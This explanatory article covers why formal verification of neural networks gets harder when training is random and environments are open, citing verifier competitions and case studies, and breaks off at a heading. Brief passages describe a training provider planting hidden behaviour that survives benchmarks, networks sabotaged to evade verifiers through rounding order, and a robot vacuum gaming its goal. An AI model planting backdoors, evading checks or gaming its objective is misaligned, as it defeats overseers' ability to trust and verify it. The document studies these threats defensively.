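# Why verifying a learning system is harder than verifying a fixed model: stochastic training and open environments

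## What verification means, and what learning changes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system has a stated property. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces it to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short factorial program always stops and returns the right number. Aircraft makers now use proof tools to check flight software of up to a few million lines, as Urban and Miné (2021) describe in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*.

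Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, are harder to verify. A network's behaviour comes from a long list of numbers, its weights, rather than from rules written by hand. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Urban and Miné found that the large majority of verification methods apply to networks only after training, and that researchers often neglect training itself. A trained network whose weights no longer change is a fixed model, which at least gives engineers a definite object to check. A learning system is a model together with the training procedure that produced it and may go on changing it. Chance enters that procedure at several points, so two runs can produce different models. If training continues after release, the model in service next month will differ from the one an engineer checked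 today.

### Networks, specifications and proofs

A network can be written as a function f(x; w), where x is the input, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, and w is the weights. The output is another list of numbers, often one score for each possible answer. Albarghouthi's first example has one input and two weights, 2 and 1. It computes 2x + 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. Current language models are functions of the same general kind, with billions of weights.

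Turing could say exactly what his program should do because mathematics already had a definition of the factorial. No such definition exists for recognising a cat or translating a sentence into Hindi. People who verify networks therefore settle for narrower properties, which they state precisely in a specification. A specification has a condition on the inputs, called the precondition, and a condition on the outputs, called the postcondition. A much-studied example is a network that helps an aircraft avoid collisions by scoring each possible manoeuvre, with the lowest-scoring one chosen. One specification, which Albarghouthi takes from Guy Katz and colleagues, requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the network's own aircraft is fast.

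An input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to prove the property false. For example, a toy network that adds 1 to its input x might have the precondition that x is at most 0.1 and the postcondition that the output is at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the property is false.

Engineers can support a specification with tests, statistics or a proof. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines testing as running a system under specified conditions and evaluating what happens. A test result covers only the inputs that somebody ran. Statistics can extend the result to untested inputs. If a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random and sees no failure, the failure rate on inputs drawn in the same way is below 0.1 per cent, with 95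 per cent confidence. That may be enough for a factory estimating its share of defective parts, but the network could still fail on a rare input, and an attacker could search for one.

A proof establishes that no counterexample exists within the region it covers, even when that region holds infinitely many inputs. The second part of the same series, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), likewise states that statistics can demonstrate that a network maintains its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it requires formal analysis. An attempt at proof can also end with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Even a successful proof is only as useful as its specification. The aircraft property above does not cover an intruder 5,000 feet away, and Albarghouthi is among those who argue that choosing the right properties is harder than verifying them.

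### How training sets the weights

Training needs a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer on an example. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, again and again. Computing the gradient over millions of examples for every small move would take far too long, so developers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random part of the data, called a batch. The update rule is:

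new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the batch

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The program starts from random weights, shuffles the data, cuts it into batches and applies the rule once for each batch. Then it reshuffles and repeats until the loss is low enough or has almost stopped falling. A training run is one execution of this whole process, and it produces one set of weights.

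Even a model with a single weight is sensitive to the order of its training data. Let the network be f(x; w) = w · x and let the loss be the squared error. Two training examples both have input 1, but the right answer is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. Training starts from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.25 and one example per batch. If the example with answer 1 is used first, w moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If it is used second, w moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25. The final weights differ even though both runs applied the update rule correctly to the same data.

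### Where chance enters

A full-sized learning system has these main sources of chance:

- Starting weights. The program draws them at random, usually from a distribution centred on zero.
- The order and selection of training data. Shuffling determines which examples share a batch and which come first. Many procedures also alter each example at random, which stretches a limited dataset further.
- Dropout. During training the program sets randomly chosen outputs inside the network to zero, which keeps the network from fitting its examples too closely.
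- Hardware rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In standard arithmetic (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many parallel units, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary.
- Sampling of outputs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it then picks one at random.

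"Sampling" has two meanings here. During training, it means choosing the data for a batch, which affects the weights. When the model is used, it means choosing an output from the model's probabilities, which affects the answer but not the weights.

Developers control much of this chance with a seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. The same seed with the same software on the same machine gives the same starting weights, shuffles and dropout, but a different machine may give different ones. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed. Rounding order also varies, and no seed controls it. According to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), by Summers and Dinneen, users can only switch this kind of nondeterminism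 on or off, and switching it off in the library they tested reduced speed by about 15 per cent. The slowdown can be greater in large language models. *DASH* (2026) reports a loss of throughput of up to 37.9 per cent, yet describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the whole training stack of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic.

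Rounding differences are small, but they matter because training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003 per cent in one operation. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, changed one copy slightly and then trained both on the same data in the same order, with no other source of randomness. Changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions early in training, but not later.

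This also means that removing one source of chance may do little to reduce the variation between models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment on language models with 300 million weights that varied the seed for starting weights and the seed for data order separately. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from just five models, but either source alone produced most of the spread. Models with similar average losses can still differ in their individual predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. The predictions became more similar early in training and then diverged. They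 converged again later in larger models, but never did in smaller ones.

Chance still affects a model's output in use, even when an operator turns sampling off and always takes the most probable piece of text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. No single user controls how many requests there are.

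### Why AI systems are harder to verify than ordinary software

The general difficulty is older than most of these measurements. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) starts with a success, the operating system core seL4, which its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. Engineers judge the correctness of such software against a fixed and known model of the machine that runs it, whereas a robot or a driverless car acts in surroundings that its designer only partly knows.

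A theorem about such a system has to be conditional. Russell and colleagues give it the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the theorem is correct, the system can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Their example of a bad requirement is that a robot vacuum cleaner should pick up as much dirt as possible. The robot can meet it by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

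Learning makes verification harder because designers use it when they lack knowledge at design time, so they cannot write down in advance what the system will have learned. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees that a learned model is probably approximately correct, but Russell and colleagues judged that these mostly covered unrealistically simple settings and needed prohibitive amounts of data even there. They saw one partial solution, proving that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, without modelling the real environment.

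Half of their contrast now seems too optimistic, because the machine is not fully known either when it runs a neural network on a GPU. The order of the additions may depend on the hardware, software version and load.

### Four claims of rising strength

When somebody calls a network "verified", the word may stand for any of four claims. Each adds something to the one before.

1. Fixed weights: for every input x in the stated region, f(x; w) has the property. This concerns one set of weights and exact arithmetic.
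2. Every computation: for every x in the region, every result that the real hardware and software could return for x has the property.
3. Every seed, or most seeds: if w(s) is the set of weights that a training run with seed s ends in, the property holds for w(s) whatever s is, or at least with a stated high probability when s is random.
4. Every later time: the property goes on holding while the weights change and the surroundings respond to what the system does.

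A verification method can be right about a network in exact arithmetic and wrong about the same network deployed on real hardware. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove this in *No Soundness in the Real World*, where they formally state the claims about exact arithmetic and about the deployed network. They also built a digit classifier that, with the same weights, was 98.11 per cent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent accurate in 32-bit arithmetic.

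A developer who retrains every month and wants to approve the training procedure only once needs the claim about seeds. A developer who trains once, freezes the weights and verifies the result can ignore the models that other seeds would have produced. Deterministic hardware doesn't remove the need for the claim, because it makes a single run repeatable without narrowing the range of models that other seeds would produce.

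The claim about later times is the hardest to verify. It involves reasoning over arbitrarily many steps in an environment whose dynamics are hard to specify, sometimes with a network that is still learning by trial and error. Albarghouthi lists these problems among the field's open challenges.

### Good behaviour and declared training

All four claims concern behaviour. A customer or an auditor may also want to know whether the developer trained the model as declared, with the stated data, code and settings. People often confuse these two questions, but answering one does not answer the other. A developer can train a model exactly as declared and still end up with one that breaks its specification, because the data were poor or the seed was unlucky.

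Conversely, good results on a finished model are weak evidence about how it was trained. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that pays an outside provider to train its model. The provider might skip part of the data, compute at lower precision to save money, or plant a hidden behaviour, and the model could still do well on benchmarks. One of the paper's own attacks changed selected predictions while leaving overall benchmark performance nearly the same.

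Records of the training run provide better evidence. Donaghy and colleagues released a language model with 1.6 billion weights and the means for outsiders to repeat any single training step and compare the result bit for bit. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method for certifying the data and updates that went into a run, tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. A developer could still pass either check with a model that behaves badly.

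Another kind of proof is about the training program. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) presents Certigrad, a training system with a machine-checked proof that the gradients it estimates from random samples equal the true gradient on average. This addresses what Russell and colleagues called the standard problem of showing that a program implements the intended algorithm. Bad training data would still produce a bad model, even with correct gradients.

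## Proving a property of a network with fixed weights

The claim about fixed weights and exact arithmetic is the easiest of the four to prove. An engineer writes a specification, chooses a verifier, runs it and interprets the result. This now works well for small networks.

### Writing the specification

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of property. Domain-specific properties come from knowledge of the task. The engineers behind the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu wrote nine, one of which forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Hyper-properties have to hold for every possible input, for example that two networks always give nearly the same output. Geometric properties concern only distances between inputs and between outputs, so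 they can be stated without knowing what the numbers mean.

The most common geometric property is local robustness, which means that a small change to a known input causes only a small change in the output. For a known input x₀ it reads:

for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars denote distance, and the engineer chooses the small numbers ε and δ. For an image classifier, the specification usually requires the label to stay the same when no pixel changes by more than ε. A program can generate one such specification for every picture in a dataset, but none of them covers a picture unlike those in the dataset. Ideally, a specification would cover every input the network will receive in use. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set for most tasks, so engineers approximate it with small regions around the training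 examples.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier takes a network and a specification and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it returns "true" only for properties that hold, and complete if, given enough time, it returns "true" for every property that holds. Either quality is easy to get on its own, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues give a more realistic example, a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none. It is complete because a true property has no counterexamples, but it will return "true" for a false property if the search misses the counterexample.

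Soundness matters more for safety than completeness, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous network, while a sound but incomplete one only wastes time by returning "unknown" for a safe network. Many tools therefore work in stages. They first search briefly for a counterexample, which quickly disproves many false properties. If they find none, they try a fast method that is sound but incomplete, and they use a slow, complete method only for properties still undecided.

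### Interval bounds on a small network

Most current verifiers work by calculating limits on the output. A small network is enough to show how. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(−x)
- y = h1 + h2

The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that the output y is at most 1.5. This network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 and the property is true. The verifier has to prove this for infinitely many values of x.

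Interval bound propagation passes a range of values through the network, one layer at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h1 lies between 0 and 1. −x has the same range as x, so h2 also lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. The upper bound is correct, but it is above 1.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown". The bound is loose because the calculation handles h1 and h2 separately, even though y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

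Better methods keep track of the connection between h1 and h2. One way, which takes a little more algebra, is to bound each ReLU by a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds always add up to 1, so y is at most 1, which completes the proof. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on linear bounds of this kind, which run efficiently on GPUs. In deeper networks, though, the small errors in these bounds accumulate from layer to layer, and the final bound is often too loose again.

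### Splitting the problem into cases

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem and try again on each part. This is branch-and-bound. In the small network the natural place to split is x = 0:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is never positive, so h2 is 0. Since h1 is at most 1, y is at most 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 1, so y is again at most 1.

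The two cases cover every input, and plain intervals now prove the property.

Splitting can also make a verifier complete. A ReLU is in one of two states, passing its input on or outputting zero. Once a case fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and standard solvers can find its exact maximum. There are finitely many combinations of states, so the process must end with a proof or a counterexample.

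The number of combinations can be enormous. Suppose an engineer takes n copies of the small network, gives each its own input and adds up their outputs. The true maximum is n, but the interval bound is 2n. Splitting one input at zero lowers the bound by 1 in both of the resulting cases. To prove that the total never exceeds n, the verifier must split every input within every case, producing 2ⁿ cases. Ten copies need 1,024 cases, and thirty need more than a billion.

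In this example, the straight-line bounds prove the same property without any splitting. Such a shortcut probably doesn't exist for every network, because Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, since it only requires running the network on it. But finding one, or proving that none exists, is as hard as many classic problems for which most researchers doubt that any method is fast in every case.

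For one of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe, Edoardo Manino turned logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a statement that may be true (1) or false (0). Part of the network evaluates a formula made from these statements, and the rest rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. The network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false to the statements satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The result concerns the worst case, however. Three of the tools in the 2025 competition solved all 100 of Manino's puzzles, which had up to 100 statements each.

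### What the competitions have measured

Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. In 2025 a tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Tools earned no bonus for speed, and the time limits for each benchmark, a set of related tasks, could total at most six hours.

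The winner was α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 tasks in the main track, or 95 per cent. The table gives its results on some benchmarks from both tracks.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
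| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | one pixel up to 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |

When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu properties, the tasks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. By 2025, the tools had improved enough that three of them solved every task within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

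The number of weights does not predict difficulty well. The largest network in the table has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger transformer, yet the tool solved all of its tasks, some of which changed only a single pixel. The number of ReLUs that can change state within the region matters more, because those ReLUs may need splitting. The Relusplitter benchmark isolates this effect by rewriting a network into one that computes the same function but has more ReLUs that change state. α,β-CROWN solved 78 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, which include some of the original networks for comparison, and no other tool solved more than 35 per cent.

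Transformers are the type of network behind language models, but the two in this benchmark have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of images correctly. The specifications allow each pixel value to change by at most 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the tasks that a simple method could prove, so the success rate on a random selection would have been higher. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark and proposed several of the others.

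Verifiers are software and can be wrong. On the image classifiers with 100 classes, a tool called NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties were true, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools contradict each other on at least 19 properties. The reason may be that NNV includes a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Another benchmark consists of 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. The tool NeuralSAT reported that 12 of them were true, and another tool, CORA, reported that 18 were.

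The most recent results, from July 2026, are in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which lists thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN again in first place. Second place went to Vibecheck, a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. There are now 3,618 tasks, but the largest network in the overview is still the one with 138 million weights. A new specification format can express properties that involve several networks at once, which the old format could not.

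If an AI system can write a leading verifier in two months, people will increasingly rely on verifiers whose code nobody has read closely. One remedy is for the verifier to output its proof in a form that a much smaller program can check, so that only the checker has to be trustworthy. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the verifier Marabou can do this for several types of network. Its built-in checker uses ordinary rounded arithmetic, which can introduce errors. Another checker uses exact arithmetic but is slower. In 2025 the competition's organisers listed making proofs compulsory as a long-term goal.

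### Two networks from outside the competitions

Competition tasks come with a written specification and a network already in a suitable format. Two case studies show how much work this saves.

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) built a small robot car that follows a road made of Lego. Its network takes a greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels and outputs the coordinates of the centre of the track. They wanted to prove that the network was locally robust, and kept it small, at 234,136 weights, to make verification possible.

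They did not succeed. α,β-CROWN was unsuited, at least without modification, to a network that outputs coordinates rather than labels. Of four other verifiers, two did not support the network's operations, one stopped with an error and one returned "unknown". NNV produced bounds, but when each pixel could change by 0.001 on the normalised scale, the horizontal position of the track could be anywhere from 9 to 107 on an image 112 pixels wide. With changes of 0.01, the bounds covered the entire image. The team also trained a second version with an extra loss term that penalised violations of the property. It satisfied the property much more often in tests, but its bounds were no tighter.

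Part of the trouble was missing tool support rather than a limit in principle. Many verifiers handled the network's pooling operation badly, although the much larger VGG-16 contains the same operation. The team also identified a problem that is harder to fix through engineering. Robustness makes sense only near particular images, so even a successful proof would have offered no real guarantee for images outside their 385-image dataset.

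Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) completed a proof in *Vancomycert* for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin. This antibiotic can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high, and fails to cure the infection if it is too low. They trained a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, to choose a dose every 12 hours from five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The aim was to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

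No network verifier can check that directly, because it depends on the patient's body as well as the network and covers an unlimited period. The team therefore looked for a simpler property of the network alone that would be sufficient. In their model of the body, one dose raises the concentration by at most K times the dose, where K depends on how quickly the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. If c is the concentration when the network chooses, it is enough that:

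c + K × dose ≤ safe limit

The inequality has to hold for every c between zero and the limit, and for all values of the other inputs within stated ranges, such as ages from 18 to 89. It is linear in the network's output, so Marabou could check it. The team then used Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to show that if the inequality holds, the patient stays below the limit after any number of doses, provided that each dose has reached its peak before the next one.

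The division of labour is elegant and could work for other drugs, but the result has limits. The body model is simple, the training data came from 50 simulated patients, and nobody evaluated how well the network treats an infection. A network that prescribed almost nothing would pass the same check. Marabou's answer also enters the Rocq proof as an assumption, without a certificate that Rocq could check.

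The definitions have a subtler gap, because the theorem's total concentration includes only what the network's own doses contribute. Any drug already in the patient's blood at the start affects the first dose but isn't counted in the total. The theorem therefore fits a patient who starts with none, and applies less fully to one who arrives from another ward with vancomycin still in the blood. Rocq can't detect this kind of problem, because the proof is correct for the given definitions.

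### How far this is from a large language model

The language model that Donaghy and colleagues released is small by current standards, but it has about 21,000 times as many weights as the larger of the two competition transformers. Language models are also harder to verify because they produce one piece of text at a time and feed each piece back in as input, so a property of a whole answer involves hundreds or thousands of connected runs of the network. Their allowed inputs are much more varied than the versions of an image made by changing its pixels by one step.

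The benchmark closest to language shows what researchers can currently do. Its designers used an existing language model to convert sentences into lists of numbers, then trained a small classifier on lists of 30 numbers each. One version of the classifier recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and drew a box around the resulting lists. The classifier must give every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has 4,000 weights, and not the language model that produced the numbers.

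The 647 counterexamples are also hard to interpret. Each one is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap and illustrate it with a yes-or-no input encoded as 1 or 0. A verifier that works with the whole range in between may return a counterexample at 0.005, which is neither yes nor no. The gap also affects proofs, because a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

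Faster verifiers would help with larger networks, but developers would still need a specification of what to prove. Suppose a verifier could settle any property of a language model in a second. To check that the model never helps anyone build a weapon, a developer would need a mathematical condition that separates text that helps from text that doesn't, for every possible request, and nobody has one. The developer could still prove narrower properties, such as that the model never outputs a particular string, or that an answer keeps its label under a fixed list of word substitutions. Such results may be useful, but they fall far short of what people usually mean by a safe language model.

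### From the network on paper to the network that runs

Everything so far has assumed exact arithmetic, but real computers round, so the order of additions matters. The standard 64-bit format represents every whole number up to 2⁵³ exactly, but above that it skips the odd ones. So 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, with this consequence:

- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, adding from left to right
- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1, adding from left to right

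In exact arithmetic, both sums are 1. A proof that the sum is at least 0.5 would be mathematically correct, but its conclusion would be false for a computer that adds in the first order.

Szász and colleagues therefore define a separate problem for the deployed network. They write r(x; w, E) for the results of running the network with weights w on input x in the environment E. The environment includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. If the order can vary from run to run, r(x; w, E) is the set of all results that have any chance of occurring. They also arrange the outputs so that zero or more means the correct label wins. The property to prove is then:

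for every x in the region that the computer can represent, and every z in r(x; w, E), z ≥ 0

The property is a precise claim about every computation the network performs. It involves no probabilities, so even one rare bad result makes it false.

They proved that the usual methods don't establish it. Interval bounds always contain the exact mathematical result, even when the verifier itself computes with rounded numbers, but they can miss results that come from adding the numbers in a different order than the verifier does. Bounds based on straight lines have the same weakness. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably give the lowest possible result, so a verifier can't simply adopt that order. The team suspects that finding the order with the most extreme result is itself NP-hard.

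To test this, they used altered digit classifiers like the one that fails in 32-bit arithmetic, and three more whose misbehaviour depended on the order of addition, each harder for a verifier to catch than the last. They ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. All ten configurations missed the misbehaviour that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on order. All ten caught the easiest, and four caught the intermediate one, which the team attributes to luck.

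These networks were sabotaged, and the hardest version never misbehaved in any of the eight environments the team tried. The team argues that nobody can list all the orders a complicated environment might use, so a sound verifier has to account for all of them. This argument is convincing when the network comes from a supplier who might be dishonest. But an honest developer's network has no hidden switch, and rounding should matter only when an output is already very close to the limit in the specification.

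In 2025 the competition's organisers found for the first time that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They scored the tools once strictly and once with a tolerance of 0.000001, and two tools swapped places between the rankings. However, a tolerance slightly changes the property, so one tool can correctly report that the original property holds while another finds a valid counterexample to the relaxed version.

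Under the 2026 rules, the organisers run each counterexample in one fixed software environment, and its input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the limit by 0.0001 or less, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring repeatable but doesn't settle whether a borderline counterexample is valid independently of the software that runs it.

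An honest developer can leave a safety margin, for example by proving that y is at most 1.4 when the requirement is 1.5. The running network then meets the requirement if the developer can also show that the total rounding error in y is at most 0.1. The margin doesn't protect against sabotage, because someone can build a network that turns a tiny rounding difference into an arbitrarily large one.

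The two networks differ in more than rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers usually read a description of the network in an exchange format called ONNX, not the code that will run. Conversion to this format is still largely manual, and nobody verifies it. The format doesn't record the order of additions. To save time, the software that runs the network may also merge layers or switch between algorithms for the same operation. Verifiers for low-level program code could in principle check the code that runs, but they struggle with code as large and complex as that of neural networks.

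### Two ways to close the gap

The first remedy is to fix the order of operations. If the computer always adds in the same order, a verifier can calculate its interval bounds in that order, with the same precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues proved that the bounds then contain the computer's actual output. The verifier must have every relevant detail of the environment, though, and a new GPU or software update may require a new proof. The number of inputs processed together also matters. One of the altered classifiers worked normally on a GPU with batches of ten images but failed with single images. On a busy server, the operator would need software that adds in the same order regardless of load.

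A slowdown is also likely, but Szász and colleagues did not measure it. The slowdowns reported for deterministic training give a rough idea of its size, but running a trained network is a different workload.

The other remedy is to use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, as long as the total fits in the space available. Developers already convert many networks to 8-bit whole numbers to save memory and time. Rounding the weights can reduce accuracy. It also produces a different function, so a proof about the original network doesn't carry over and the developer has to verify the converted one. Marabou and α,β-CROWN are designed for real numbers and generally can't verify converted networks. Cordeiro and colleagues describe alternatives that encode the network as a problem about individual bits or whole-number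 equations and pass it to a general-purpose solver.

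## Choosing a claim when training and outputs are random

Each proof described so far applies to one list of weights. A verifier calculates its bounds from those weights, so it has to start again when a new training run produces different ones. The single-weight model described earlier ended at w = 1.25 or w = 1.75, depending on the order of its two training examples. Suppose the specification requires w · x to be at most 1.5 for every x between 0 and 1. The model with w = 1.25 meets the specification, because its largest output is 1.25, but the model with w = 1.75 violates it at x = 1. A proof that one model meets the specification therefore doesn't show whether the other does.

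An assessor therefore has to decide what to claim. There are three options, at very different prices:

- Certify one frozen model. The developer stops training, keeps one set of weights and verifies it. This takes a single training run, but every retrained model needs a new proof.
- Estimate how often training runs satisfy the property. The developer trains many models with different seeds, checks each one and infers a limit on the share of runs that fail. The result covers future runs of the same procedure, but it allows for some failures, and somebody has to pay for all the training.
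- Prove the property for every run. This takes bounds on all the weights that training could reach, which are much harder to compute than bounds on the outputs of one network.

In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue for verifying probabilistic claims. Because learning algorithms are random, they think it highly unlikely that a trained network will behave correctly on every input, and they would accept a network that fails only on very unlikely inputs. That standard is reasonable for a claim about all inputs, provided that nobody deliberately searches for the unlikely ones. The competition results show that random training doesn't prevent proofs about small regions of inputs.

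### What changes when only the seed changes

The choice matters only if runs differ in ways that the specification covers. Researchers check this by training the same network many times, changing only the random seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary test photographs, the copies had nearly the same accuracy, with an average of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

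D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified. It can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data, and nothing in it favours the ones that also behave well elsewhere. Copies of a model can therefore get worse by different amounts on unfamiliar data. If the unfamiliar data were the only problem, every copy would get worse by about the same amount.

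They found the same pattern in medicine and language. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in their random starting weights, varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. For language, they pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 separate times. Pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text, and fine-tuning is a shorter stage on data for a particular task, here judging how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on that task. But the correlation between their treatment of professions as male or female and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a developer could not have known from the task score alone where in that range a model fell.

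### Stable averages and changing answers

Differences in test scores can also make runs look more unequal than they are. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with identical settings. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on a test of 10,000 images, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. To check whether the high-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the test images in half. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of fresh images.

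This happens because runs make nearly independent errors. Imagine a test of 10,000 images in which every run gets the same 9,000 right and has a 50 per cent chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right. The average accuracy is 95 per cent. The number of hard images a run gets right varies like the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of about 16, or 0.16 percentage points of accuracy. Yet any two runs will differ on about 500 images, with each run right on about half of those.

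Jordan's data are close to what independent errors would produce. In those data, 36.2 per cent of runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97 per cent of runs would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did.

Jordan also found two exceptions. In 1,000 fine-tunings of the larger version of BERT, which is notoriously unstable, the runs differed in real quality, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points on fresh data, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. Runs also differed more on images unlike the training data, which agrees with what D'Amour and colleagues found. For 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on the usual kind of photograph and 0.257 on sketches. Training for longer does not always reduce the variation. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural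 Network Optimization* reports similar variation between runs whether training made 50 passes through the data or 2,000.

A stable average is useful to a company that cares about its overall error rate, but much less useful for checking a specification, which usually concerns particular inputs. If 30 per cent of runs misread one stop sign, the average accuracy on a large test barely changes, but a property that covers that sign fails in all of those runs.

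### Language models across seeds

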